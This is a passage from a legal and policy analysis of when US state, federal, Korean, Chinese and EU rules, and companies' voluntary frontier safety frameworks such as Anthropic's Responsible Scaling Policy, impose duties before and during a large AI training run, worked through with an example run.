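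A company already above the thresholds needs this statement from 1 January. The newcomer in the example needs it by 1 March, but only if it trains at least partly in New York. If its chips are in Texas and its researchers are in San Francisco, it can probably wait until it offers the model to New Yorkers. The penalty for not having a statement is $1,000 a day, or $180,000 over an entire $300 million training run.

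The form might become more useful later, because it must contain "all the information required by the office", and the office may write further reporting rules where they would help safety and transparency. The office could perhaps ask companies to list the large runs they expect to start, which would restore much of what the federal government lost in January 2025. A company would probably object that a statement about its identity and ownership should not have to include its research plans. The examples in the act, such as information after an incident and copies of frameworks, give the office only limited support.

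### Illinois

Illinois became the third state with such a law on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Its main new requirement is an annual audit. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that large developers must hire an independent third party to check their compliance, which neither California nor New York requires.

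The Illinois definition of a frontier developer nearly matches theirs, but omits the phrase about what the person "intends to use". It covers a person who "trains, or initiates the training of, a frontier model using computing power" above the threshold. On the first day of the example run, the developer has initiated training but has used almost no computing power. The word "initiates" suggests that Illinois means to cover the developer from that day. But the developer could argue that coverage begins only on 29 April, when the total passes 10^26. The Californian wording leaves much less room for that argument.

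The dates make the question less urgent. From 1 January 2027, a large developer needs a disclosure statement to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in Illinois. New York also requires a statement, but the Illinois one must be renewed every year. In the engrossed version of the Illinois bill, the penalty for not having one was also $1,000 a day. The framework is due on 1 January 2028, and audits start then or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later. The example run starts and finishes in 2027, so a company training in Illinois would have to identify itself before training but would not need any safety document.

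Once the audits begin, the auditor will see unredacted documents and report on whether the developer has substantially complied with its framework. This could expose a company that ignored its own rules during a training run. But the auditor can examine preparations for training only if the framework covers them.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states have together established a de facto national standard, because developers will offer their advanced models in all three and across the country. That is convincing for frameworks and release reports, but the common standard requires little for training. A company must have a general framework by the time it starts its first very large run, and in two of the states it must also have registered by then.

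### Federal proposals in 2026

In June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, under which developers of certain frontier models can voluntarily let federal agencies review them. The Congressional Research Service describes the order as expanding voluntary oversight while stopping short of licensing or preclearance. Mondaq's *Balancing Innovation and Risk* adds that the order may not be read as authorising a mandatory licence or permit to develop or release a model. The order therefore cannot be used to require permission to train, though a company may still choose to tell the government about a training run in advance.

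Congress has considered stronger measures, mostly aimed at release. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would require developers above a compute threshold to submit their models to a Department of Energy testing programme. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, a model would have to be tested before a company could put it on the market. Compulsory government tests are a much heavier burden than anything in the state laws, but they cannot be run until there is a model to test.

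In the House, Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, published a 269-page discussion draft in June, a few days after the President signed the order. Mollenkamp reported for CQ Roll Call that the draft would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years. On 23 July, the two members and four co-sponsors introduced a more focused bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), or H.R. 9925. In early September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no action on the bill since it was referred to two committees on the day it was introduced. Unless Congress passes the bill before the current term ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

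The FRONTIER Act covers anyone who has trained, or "initiated the training of", a model above 10^26 operations. Like the Illinois law, it doesn't count compute that a developer only intends to use. It has three tiers of developer. A "large" developer has had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years, which would include heavily funded start-ups that the states' revenue test misses. A "very large" developer has had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion.

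A large developer would have to publish a framework that meets federal minimum requirements. The developer would have to explain how it decides whether to release a model and whether to use it internally, but not how it decides whether to train one. The framework would be due one year after the act becomes law or 90 days after the company first qualifies as large, whichever is later. This gives developers more time than California does. If the one-year period had already ended and the example company first qualified on 1 March 2027, its framework would be due on 30 May. By that morning, the company would have completed exactly half the training run, performing 1.5×10^26 operations and spending $150 million.

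The same grace period applies to registration. Once it ends, a large developer could not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a disclosure statement, which again lists names, addresses, owners and contacts.

| | When a first run brings a company under the law | When its framework is due | Does it need to register in order to train? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California (SB 53) | At the start, if it intends to pass 10^26 | At once | No |
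| New York (RAISE) | At the start, if it intends to pass 10^26 | At once, from 1 January 2027 | Yes, if it trains in the state |
| Illinois | Probably at the start | From 1 January 2028 | Yes, if it trains in the state |
| FRONTIER Act (not passed) | Probably at the start | At least 90 days later | Yes, after at least 90 days |

This difference in timing matters because the bill would also displace the state laws. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists SB 53, RAISE and the Illinois law as targets of the bill's preemption clause, which would bar states from imposing their own duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting for catastrophic risk. A newcomer that California now requires to have its framework ready on the first day of training would gain three months.

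In exchange, section 8 of the bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the "development, deployment, or internal use" of a frontier model after finding that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. No state has this power. A provisional order, which needs only a preliminary determination, would last up to 45 days. A final order would last up to 90 days and could be renewed with a new finding. For the example run, 45 days is a quarter of the planned training time and 90 days is half.

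The Secretary could also define a restriction by the absence of "specified safeguards or security measures". An order could therefore forbid a company to continue a run until it had fixed a particular weakness in its data centre, which is the closest any of these proposals comes to making security a condition of training. The power would be hard to use before the first weight update and looks better suited to stopping a run that has already gone wrong. The Secretary would need a factual basis for calling the danger present or impending, and with no model yet, the evidence would have to come from elsewhere, such as a known intrusion or the behaviour of an earlier model.

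Very large developers would also have to hire a licensed "independent verification organization" to assess their risk management continuously and report at least every six months. The organisation could judge whether a company's safeguards were adequate, whereas an Illinois auditor checks only compliance. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours. The bill does not require an assessment before each training run, though an assessor working inside the company between releases might well learn of a dangerous run before it starts.

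### South Korea and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, requires operators of AI systems above a compute threshold to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's lifecycle, maintain a system for managing safety incidents, and report the results to the science ministry (Article 32). The government has set the threshold by decree at 10^26 operations. It counts the total compute that training has used, not the compute a company plans to use, so the duty fits a model that is finished or far into training better than one that is still planned. The act does not make any assessment a condition for starting training.

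China regulates training data more directly than any of the American laws. Its Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, require providers to use training data from lawful sources, respect intellectual property and obtain consent for personal information where the law requires it. A 2024 technical standard, *Basic Security Requirements for Generative AI Service*, sets out a procedure for meeting part of these requirements. Providers sample each source before collecting data from it, and reject the source if more than 5% of the content is illegal or harmful. They check the data again after collection, before training.

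However, the standard mainly targets political, discriminatory or otherwise unlawful content, which has little to do with weapons or loss of control. Enforcement also comes late, when companies offer a service to the public. Providers whose services could influence public opinion must then pass a security assessment and register their algorithms with the authorities. The Interim Measures exempt companies that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in China, so a laboratory could train a very large model on unfiltered data and use it internally without breaching the measures.

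## What does the EU AI Act ask of a provider before and during training?

The EU AI Act, at least as the European Commission interprets it, requires a developer to report a training run that it is still planning. None of the American, Korean or Chinese laws now in force does. The act binds "providers", meaning those who develop a model and place it on the EU market, and the Commission applies this definition wherever the company is established. The developer in the example therefore comes under the act even if it trains in Texas, provided it intends to offer the model in the EU.

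### Models with systemic risk

The EU AI Act imposes some duties on every provider of a general-purpose AI model, which is a model that can competently perform a wide range of tasks. As a working test, the Commission considers a model general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or can generate images or video from text.

Providers have further duties if their model poses "systemic risk". Under Article 51, a model falls into this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models. This standard rises as the best models improve. Nobody can test a model against it before training, so the act presumes that a model has these capabilities once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less compute, based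 on other criteria.

SB 1047 left it unclear which compute belonged to a training run, but the European Commission has a general rule that providers should count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. This includes pretraining and any later training that updates the weights, such as reinforcement learning. It also includes generating private synthetic data, even data the provider throws away, so a provider that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 should count the compute for all 100. Providers can leave out compute used for safety tests, failed experiments, and training separate reward models, which score the main model's answers during reinforcement learning.

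The 10^25 threshold may no longer be the right one. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting of the EU's Code of Practice on safety and security wrote that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 providers would be covered. They warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years. The Commission made reviewing the threshold one of its priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). In April, however, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that the Commission had not committed to changing it, although tens of models were about to exceed it.

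*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the act in July 2026 but did not change Articles 51 to 55. The example run would use thirty times the threshold compute, so it would stay within the law's scope even if the threshold rose tenfold.

### Notification before the run

Article 52(1) contains the earliest duty. In the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a provider whose model meets the condition for high-impact capabilities "shall notify the Commission without delay". It has at most two weeks from when the model meets the condition "or it becomes known that it will be met".

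The last phrase allows the duty to apply before the model has passed the threshold but does not specify how long before. According to Recital 112, providers can tell from their planning whether a model will meet the threshold "before the training is completed". On its own, this would allow a notice halfway through the run. But in its July 2025 guidelines, the European Commission reasons that this planning happens before the large pretraining run, so providers "should estimate" their cumulative compute before they start that run. If the estimate is above the threshold, they should notify the Commission within two weeks.

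The notice gives the estimated compute to two significant figures, such as 3.0×10^26 FLOP, and describes how the provider reached the estimate. The provider can count the hours its chips will run or calculate the operations from the model's architecture. Either way, the estimate must be accurate to within 30% in the provider's best judgement. For the example run, this allows a true figure between 2.1×10^26 and 3.9×10^26, a range far above the threshold. The margin matters more to a company that expects to use 8×10^24 FLOP, because its estimate can be acceptable under the guidelines even if the real total is 1.04×10^25, just over the threshold.

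The Commission says a provider below the threshold should closely monitor its actual and expected compute throughout training and afterwards. This works fairly well when a developer adds reinforcement learning to a model it had planned in good faith to keep below the threshold. The two-week notification period starts when the developer knows that the extra training will take the model over 10^25, which is normally when it approves that training. Pretraining may be over by then, but the Commission still learns of the new stage at or near its start.

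It is harder to say when a provider of a very large model first "knows". A research team may propose a run in October, the board may approve the budget in December, and the engineers may fix the final design on 1 January. The guidelines refer to what a provider can "reasonably foresee" as "reasonably likely", which suggests that it knows by the time the board approves the budget, or even earlier. The European Commission's *General FAQ* is looser and tells providers to notify "when developing" such a model. A company that wants to delay notification could argue with some plausibility that its plans were not yet firm, but this would be difficult after it had reserved 34,000 chips for six months.

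The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the act authoritatively. But the Commission will base its enforcement on the interpretation in the guidelines, and it has already applied that interpretation to planned training. When the duties took effect on 2 August 2025, the Commission expected companies that were still only planning to train a systemic-risk model for the EU market to notify it within two weeks.

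A provider can use the same notice to argue that its model will not pose systemic risk despite its size. The Commission then asks for information about the model's anticipated capabilities, including "forecasted benchmark results", based for instance on scaling analyses that extrapolate from smaller models. The provider bears the burden of proof and cannot rely on safeguards it plans to add. Its duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. A provider makes this forecast only if it wants to avoid the classification, so most notices need no prediction beyond the compute.

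A provider does not have to wait for a reply to its notice before it starts training. Article 52 gives the Commission no power to approve or refuse a run, and the two-week notice period can end after training has begun. For example, if a company fixes its plan on 25 February and starts training on 1 March, its notice is due on 11 March. The only step the Commission expressly places before the first weight update is the compute estimate, and it does so in non-binding guidance.

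The Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after the large pretraining run as part of the same model's lifecycle. If the company in the example uses another 3×10^26 FLOP for reinforcement learning in 2028, it does not have to notify the Commission again, although its other duties continue. This is a considerable gap in an early warning system if the use of reinforcement learning keeps growing.

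If a different company does the extra training, it becomes the provider of the modified model if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the example model, this threshold would be 10^26 FLOP. If the company neither knows nor can estimate the original figure, the threshold is instead a third of 10^25, or about 3.3×10^24 FLOP. A company that modifies a systemic-risk model on this scale must notify the Commission too, and can know before it starts training that it will have to.

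### Can duties tied to the market apply during training?

The remaining duties are in Articles 53 to 55. Article 53 requires every provider to draw up technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. Article 54 requires providers outside the EU to appoint a representative in the EU before they place a model on the market. Under Article 55, providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and maintain adequate cybersecurity.

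A company could argue from the act's text that none of this applies before release. In the middle of a training run, it might say that it is not yet a provider, because the act defines a provider as someone who develops a model *and* places it on the market. It might also say that it does not yet have a regulated model, because the act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they reach the market.

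But this reading would make much of the act pointless. Almost every large model passes 10^25 FLOP during training, months before release, so the words "will be met" in Article 52 would almost never have any effect. Article 55, as worded in Springlex's *Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, refers to risks that may stem from "the development" of a model as well as from its sale and use. Recital 114 calls for measures along the model's entire lifecycle. EU law also prefers interpretations that give a provision practical effect, a principle called *effet utile*. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) applies this principle to interpret part of the Code.

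Legal scholars seem to favour the broader reading for models headed for the market. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) discusses at length whether the act covers models that stay inside a company, but separately says that covered models carry duties before public deployment, citing Article 55 as an example. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) likewise describes the duties of providers of systemic-risk models as continuous across the lifecycle.

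If that is right, the starting date is still unclear, because the European Commission gives two. It says that the lifecycle begins with the large pretraining run, which starts on 1 March in the example. But it also says that a provider must comply once its model meets the condition in Article 51, which happens on 6 March, when total training compute passes 10^25 FLOP. The run uses $10 million of computing between the two dates, but the difference is unlikely to matter in practice, because no company would wait until the sixth day of training to install its security. Neither date falls before training, so Article 55 is strictly a lifecycle duty. A provider that has done nothing by 28 February has not yet breached it, but will be in breach very soon afterwards if it has no security for the weights.

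The four duties in Article 53 differ in when a provider must act on them. The Commission requires the technical documentation and the training summary for models that a company places on the market, so a provider that has kept adequate records can finish both after training. The copyright policy applies throughout the lifecycle and in practice must work even earlier, because providers have to identify and respect the choices of rights holders who have reserved their works against text and data mining. Providers do this when they collect data, and their decisions are hard to reverse later. The Commission recognises this difficulty for models placed on the market before August 2025, whose providers do not have to retrain them or make them unlearn material where this is impossible or would be disproportionately burdensome. In effect, the act therefore requires providers to have their training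 data in order before training begins only with respect to copyright, and has no such rule for data about pathogens or cyberattacks.

All these duties apply only if the provider places the model on the EU market or at least intends to. A company that trains a model purely for its own research could reasonably doubt that it has to notify anyone. The Commission has narrowed this gap somewhat by counting internal use as placing on the market if the model's work is "essential" to what the company supplies to others or affects people's rights in the EU. When the example company's engineers start using the model for everyday coding on 15 September, that use might meet the first test. That would depend largely on whether the company could still provide its products without the model, and on how the Court of Justice would interpret "essential".

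### The Code of Practice in order of time

Article 55 does not specify which evaluations a provider must carry out, or when. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, finished in July 2025, supplies this detail. Companies that choose to sign it can rely on it to demonstrate compliance. The act uses "shall", the guidelines use "should", and the Code states what signatories "will" do. Its Safety and Security chapter, in the Future of Life Institute's edition, concerns only models with systemic risk.

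A signatory first needs a Safety and Security Framework, the Code's version of a frontier safety framework. It commits to confirm the framework no later than four weeks after notifying the Commission and two weeks before placing the model on the market. Confirming a framework means obtaining the approvals that the company's own governance rules require. The company then has five business days to give an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. An October 2026 Commission report on the Code still refers to the July 2025 measures on frameworks and responsibilities, and the Digital Omnibus did not change the notification rule on which the four-week deadline depends.

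The framework must describe the measures the company has taken or plans to take. It must set out the criteria for deciding whether a risk is acceptable, including risk tiers defined by what a model can do, and outline the safeguards each tier would require. It must also name who is responsible for which risks, explain whether governments or other outsiders influence decisions to proceed, and estimate when the company's models will reach the next tier.

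In the example, the company must notify by 15 January and confirm its framework by 12 February, 17 days before training starts. The Code does not guarantee this order, which depends on the company's schedule, so training can lawfully start before the company has confirmed its framework. If the company had fixed its plan on 1 February, the framework would have been due on 15 March. By that morning, the run would have used 2.3×10^25 FLOP and cost about $23 million. A company that uses the full period for each step needs to fix its plan at least 42 days before training to confirm its framework before training starts.

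A signatory that has already released a model will normally have a framework when it plans the next one. Measure 1.3 requires it to reassess that framework if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the framework has been "or will be" materially undermined. One example is a coming change in how the company develops models that could foreseeably make the risks unacceptable. The assessment must consider how the company expects to develop models over the following 12 months. A company that plans a much larger reinforcement learning stage than before may therefore have to review its framework before the run starts. The company itself judges whether it has reasonable grounds.

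Once training starts, signatories "will continuously" assess and mitigate systemic risks. They run what the Code calls lighter-touch evaluations, such as automated tests, at "trigger points" that they choose and justify in the framework. A trigger point can be a date, an amount of training compute, a stage of development, or a change in who has access to the model. If the example company chose a trigger point every 5×10^25 FLOP, it would test the model every 30 days, six times in all, with the last test at the end of training. If the results are worrying, it must broaden or deepen its assessment. The Code sets no minimum number of trigger points, so another company could choose two and still comply if it justified that choice well enough.

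These tests go well beyond what SB 1047 would have required during a training run. But a quick automated test of a half-trained model may miss abilities that appear only after post-training. The Code partly allows for this by requiring companies to include a safety margin when they judge whether risks are acceptable. The margin must account for possible improvements in capability after the assessment and for tests that fail to reveal everything the model can do.

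Measure 4.2 is the Code's strongest provision on training. Signatories "will only proceed with the development", release or use of a model if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. If the risks are unacceptable, or will foreseeably become so soon, they must take measures to make them acceptable "prior to proceeding".

The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) could suggest that this also forbids a company to *start* training until it has made that determination, because the overview tells signatories to evaluate the risks before "progressing with development or deployment". A company could make some judgement before training by using literature reviews, expert interviews and forecasts of general trends, all of which the Code lists as sources of information that need no model.

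The full text fits better with reading Measure 4.2 as a condition for continuing development. It requires the full process of identifying, analysing and accepting or rejecting risks "at least before placing the model on the market", and sets no earlier date for the first determination. The tiers must be measurable and depend on the model's capabilities, and the model does not yet exist on 1 March. If a trigger-point test in May indicates that the model is about to enter a tier for which the company lacks adequate safeguards, the company may not simply carry on.

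Even then, the Code is vague about what stopping means. The specific responses it lists are restricting the model's availability on the market or withholding it, adding safeguards, and repeating the assessment. It does not list a pause in training, although the words "prior to proceeding" seem to require one if the danger comes from further development. A company might argue that it can keep training while it improves its security, because the improvements make the risk acceptable. That argument would probably be right if the work took two days, but not if it took two months.

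Signatories must complete the full assessment before release and give the AI Office the Safety and Security Model Report "by the time they place a model on the market". The Office can let a company that acts in good faith submit the full report up to 15 business days late, if the company immediately provides an interim version with its reasons for proceeding, including how it decided to proceed with development. The Office can therefore examine the decisions of March and May, but may not see the explanation until November. The Office encourages "close informal cooperation" during training, which could give it some of this information earlier.

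The table applies these steps to the example, assuming the company is a signatory, releases the model in the EU on 1 November, and uses all the time available.

| Date in 2027 | Step | Operative words | Does the start of training depend on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January | Estimate of cumulative compute | "should estimate" before the run | Yes, but only under non-binding guidelines |
| 15 January | Notification to the Commission | "shall notify" | No |
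| 12 February | Approval of the framework | "will have confirmed" | No |
| 19 February | Unredacted copy to the AI Office | "will provide" | No |
| 1 March to 27 August | Tests at trigger points | "will continuously" assess | No |
| 1 March to 27 August | Decisions on whether to go on | "will only proceed" | Probably not, but continuing does |
| 15 September | Use by the company's engineers | "will only proceed" | No |
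| 1 November | Full assessment and Model Report | "will conduct", "will provide" | No |

If the use in September counts as placing the model on the market, the assessment and the report are due then, nearly seven weeks earlier than the table shows.

### Providers that have not signed

A provider can refuse to sign the Code, or sign only some of its chapters. It must still notify the Commission by 15 January, because that duty comes from the act itself, and Article 55 still applies to it in full. But no rule then requires it to approve a framework within four weeks or choose trigger points, and none explicitly commits it to proceed only if the risks are acceptable. It has to assess and mitigate systemic risks by "alternative adequate means", and can try to show that a schedule different from the Code's is adequate.

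The European Commission expects providers that have not signed the Code to report the measures they have taken and explain how these satisfy the act, for instance through a gap analysis that compares them with the Code. A company that had run no tests during a six-month training run would have to explain that gap. Non-signatories may also receive more requests for information and for access to the model throughout its lifecycle. The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce these duties. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, interprets them as showing that the Office expects providers either to have signed the Code or to comply with its three chapters in another way.

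The original Article 56(6) let the Commission approve a code by an implementing act and give it general validity throughout the Union. This might have made the four-week deadline and the decision to proceed apply to every provider, but the European Union removed the power in the July 2026 amendments. The Commission now assesses whether a code is adequate and publishes the result. Formal European standards may eventually replace the Code, but for a run that starts in March 2027, a company that has not signed the Code has only one fixed date before training, which concerns a single number.

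## What have AI companies promised about pausing training?

AI companies have promised more than any of these laws require. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen of them agreed not to develop a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they had set. A pause commitment is a promise to stop or delay training until stated safeguards are in place. Anthropic, the company best known for making one, withdrew it in February 2026. Nine months later its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for a law that could impose a similar requirement on the whole industry.

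### The Seoul commitments

The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024. The first signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. More companies had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, reproduces the full text as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

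Two passages concern training. In the first, the companies agree to assess risks across a model's lifecycle, including before deployment and, "as appropriate, before and during training". "As appropriate" applies only to training, so a company must assess a model before deploying it but can decide whether an earlier assessment is appropriate.

The second passage contains the pause commitment. Each company sets thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, and continues to develop a model only if it judges that the remaining risk would stay below those thresholds. "In the extreme", it will not develop or deploy the model if no mitigation can keep the risk below them. Read literally, this applies even before training starts, so if the developer in the example concluded in January 2027 that it could not control the planned model, it would have to abandon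 the March run.

But the company makes that judgement itself, against its own thresholds and without any test results. Governments may contribute to the thresholds but do not approve them. The final clause also applies only if mitigations *cannot* be applied, and a company will rarely concede that while its engineers are still working on them.

Under the Seoul text, the signatories' approaches also "may evolve in the future", provided that they explain the changes publicly. This applies to all eight numbered paragraphs, including the one with the pause commitment, so a company can rewrite its promise to halt without clearly breaking the text. The signatories also promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in France in February 2025, and those frameworks contain most of the detailed promises.

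### Anthropic's promise before 2026

Anthropic had made a similar promise eight months before Seoul. Version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, set out AI Safety Levels, which required stricter safeguards for models with more dangerous abilities. The levels were modelled loosely on those for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Anthropic wrote that the scheme implied a commitment to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it was scaling faster than it could put the required safeguards in place. It could loosen the restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent.

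Anthropic's scheme defined levels 2 and 3 in detail but left level 4 and above largely undefined. In a post on the policy's third version, Anthropic (2026) explained that it could not at the time specify the right safeguards for models several generations away. It had at first promised to have tests for each new level ready by the time it developed models at the level below, but it dropped that promise in March 2025.

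Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from October 2024, made explicit the company's commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. The fuller wording in version 2.2, from May 2025, limited this commitment to models "capable of causing catastrophic harm". To apply that wording before training began, Anthropic would have needed to know what the model would be capable of.

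If a model turned out to need stronger security than Anthropic had in place, the policy barred the company from training another of equal or greater ability. Staff would compare the new model with the existing one during pretraining, and if it caught up, they would pause training until the security was ready. The promise was therefore usually a condition for continuing a run. Under this rule, the example company would have stopped after spending $100 million if its new model had caught up on 29 April. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, could also approve interim measures that gave the same level of assurance.

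The second version already contained an exception to the promise for competition. The exception applied only if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic might then lower its own requirements, because its contribution to the total risk would be small. It would also have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

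The promise seems to have affected what Anthropic did. The company says that the policy pushed it to develop better classifiers, programs that detect and block dangerous requests and answers, and that it activated its level 3 safeguards in May 2025. That same month, it published version 2.2, which no longer required level 3 security to withstand sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the dangers at that level did not depend much on the few employees able to steal a model. That may well be right, but the revision also shows that a company can meet a condition for training partly by changing the condition.

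### What changed in version 3.0

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, removed the general commitment. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of other companies from what it recommends for the whole industry. Under the recommendations, a developer of AI that can automate AI research should make a strong argument that even teams backed by leading states will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing its models. Anthropic says of these recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

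In its post, Anthropic gave three reasons. The first was that its thresholds had proved much more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not establish that the risk was high. It had supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were also ambiguous, and more powerful models were available before such studies finished. The second reason was a political climate hostile to regulation. The third was that one company might be unable to achieve the safeguards for higher levels on its own. Anthropic cited a report in which the research organisation RAND judged that security against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

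The third reason is the most persuasive, though the timing is awkward. On 10 February, Anthropic wrote in its policy log that one of its thresholds for automated AI research was becoming increasingly difficult to rule out. Two weeks later, Anthropic removed the pause commitment. It acknowledges the connection, saying that it chose to restructure the policy "before we reach these higher levels". It could instead have defined the missing levels so that they were easy to satisfy, but it thought this would undermine the policy's purpose. Critics can fairly reply that Anthropic dropped the commitment just as it was becoming likely to restrict what the company could do.

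The remaining promises are conditional and appear in Appendix A. Two of them apply to "highly capable" models, which in version 3.0 meant models that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one year.

| Situation in Appendix A | What Anthropic promises | Can it delay training? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or will imminently, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, until Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead |
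| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of this kind | To match or exceed those competitors' reduction of risk | Yes, until it does |
| Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor uses a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

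The first promise applies only while Anthropic is ahead. If it had a three-month lead, its rivals could end the delay by catching up. The second promise no longer applies if even one competitor with a comparable model has weak safeguards. Appendix A therefore requires no delay in a close race where at least one company has weak safeguards, which is probably both the most dangerous situation it could have covered and the most likely.

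The first promise covers a model that Anthropic "will imminently" develop, so it could prevent a training run from starting. Before training, Anthropic would need to predict the capabilities of its own model and its rivals' models, and it warns that it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies.

### Versions 3.1 to 3.4

In April 2026 Anthropic published version 3.1 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which clarified that the company could pause development whenever it thought this appropriate, even if the policy did not require it. Anthropic said this had also been true under version 3.0. The clarification imposed no duty, since a company can always stop its own training.

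Two further versions followed that spring. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has been in force since 8 July and was still listed as current when Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December. In cases outside Appendix A, Anthropic says it "would strongly consider pausing development and/or deployment" to make its models safer. This goes further than saying that it may pause, but it does not commit the company to pausing.

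Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether development may go ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board, of their decision. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that competitors pose similar risks, the board and the trust must both approve the risk report.

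On 10 November 2026, Anthropic said in a stock market filing that it had met its threshold for automated AI research because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, as Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. The system card for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, stated with some uncertainty that this model had not met the threshold. The evaluation organisation METR had already assessed older models in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

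Under version 2.2, if Anthropic had reached a comparable level without the required security, it would have had to stop training more capable models or find an equivalent interim measure. Under version 3.4, the main fixed consequence is an outside review of Anthropic's risk report, required only if the company has heavily redacted the public version. Appendix A adds a delay only if one of its first two situations applies. The policy defines "highly capable" model by model, so it is unclear whether a finding about Anthropic's overall progress would meet that definition.

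California's SB 53 makes a large developer's published framework binding. However, Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and addresses SB 53 in a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework. Unless that document repeats the promises in Appendix A, California probably cannot enforce them as part of the framework SB 53 requires.

### What other companies promised

According to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first policy. Other large developers followed around the time of the French summit or later in 2025. Companies often revise these documents, so each version's date matters.

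OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) defines two levels of dangerous capability. A model at the "High" level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one at the "Critical" level needs them during development too. OpenAI had not yet worked out what the Critical safeguards should be, and promised to "halt further development" of a model at that level until it had. The company's leaders make these decisions on the advice of an internal Safety Advisory Group, and a board committee can overrule them. In August 2026, the month of OpenAI's first pause in reinforcement learning, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* that the company was replacing parts of this system.

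Under Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (February 2025), the company similarly stops development if a model could uniquely enable one of the catastrophes Meta lists and Meta cannot reduce the risk enough. Senior leaders make that decision. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (February 2025) has the broadest trigger. If Microsoft identifies a risk it cannot sufficiently mitigate, it will pause development and deployment until its methods improve. Because the trigger is a risk rather than a test result, Microsoft could in principle apply it to a training run that is planned but not started.

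In the first version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (May 2024), Google DeepMind said that if a model reached a warning threshold before safeguards were ready, the company would pause further deployment or development, or take extra precautions such as more precise tests. The September 2025 version instead concentrates on reviews before external launch and, for models that could greatly speed up AI research, before large-scale internal deployment. Councils within Google and Google DeepMind conduct or approve these reviews.

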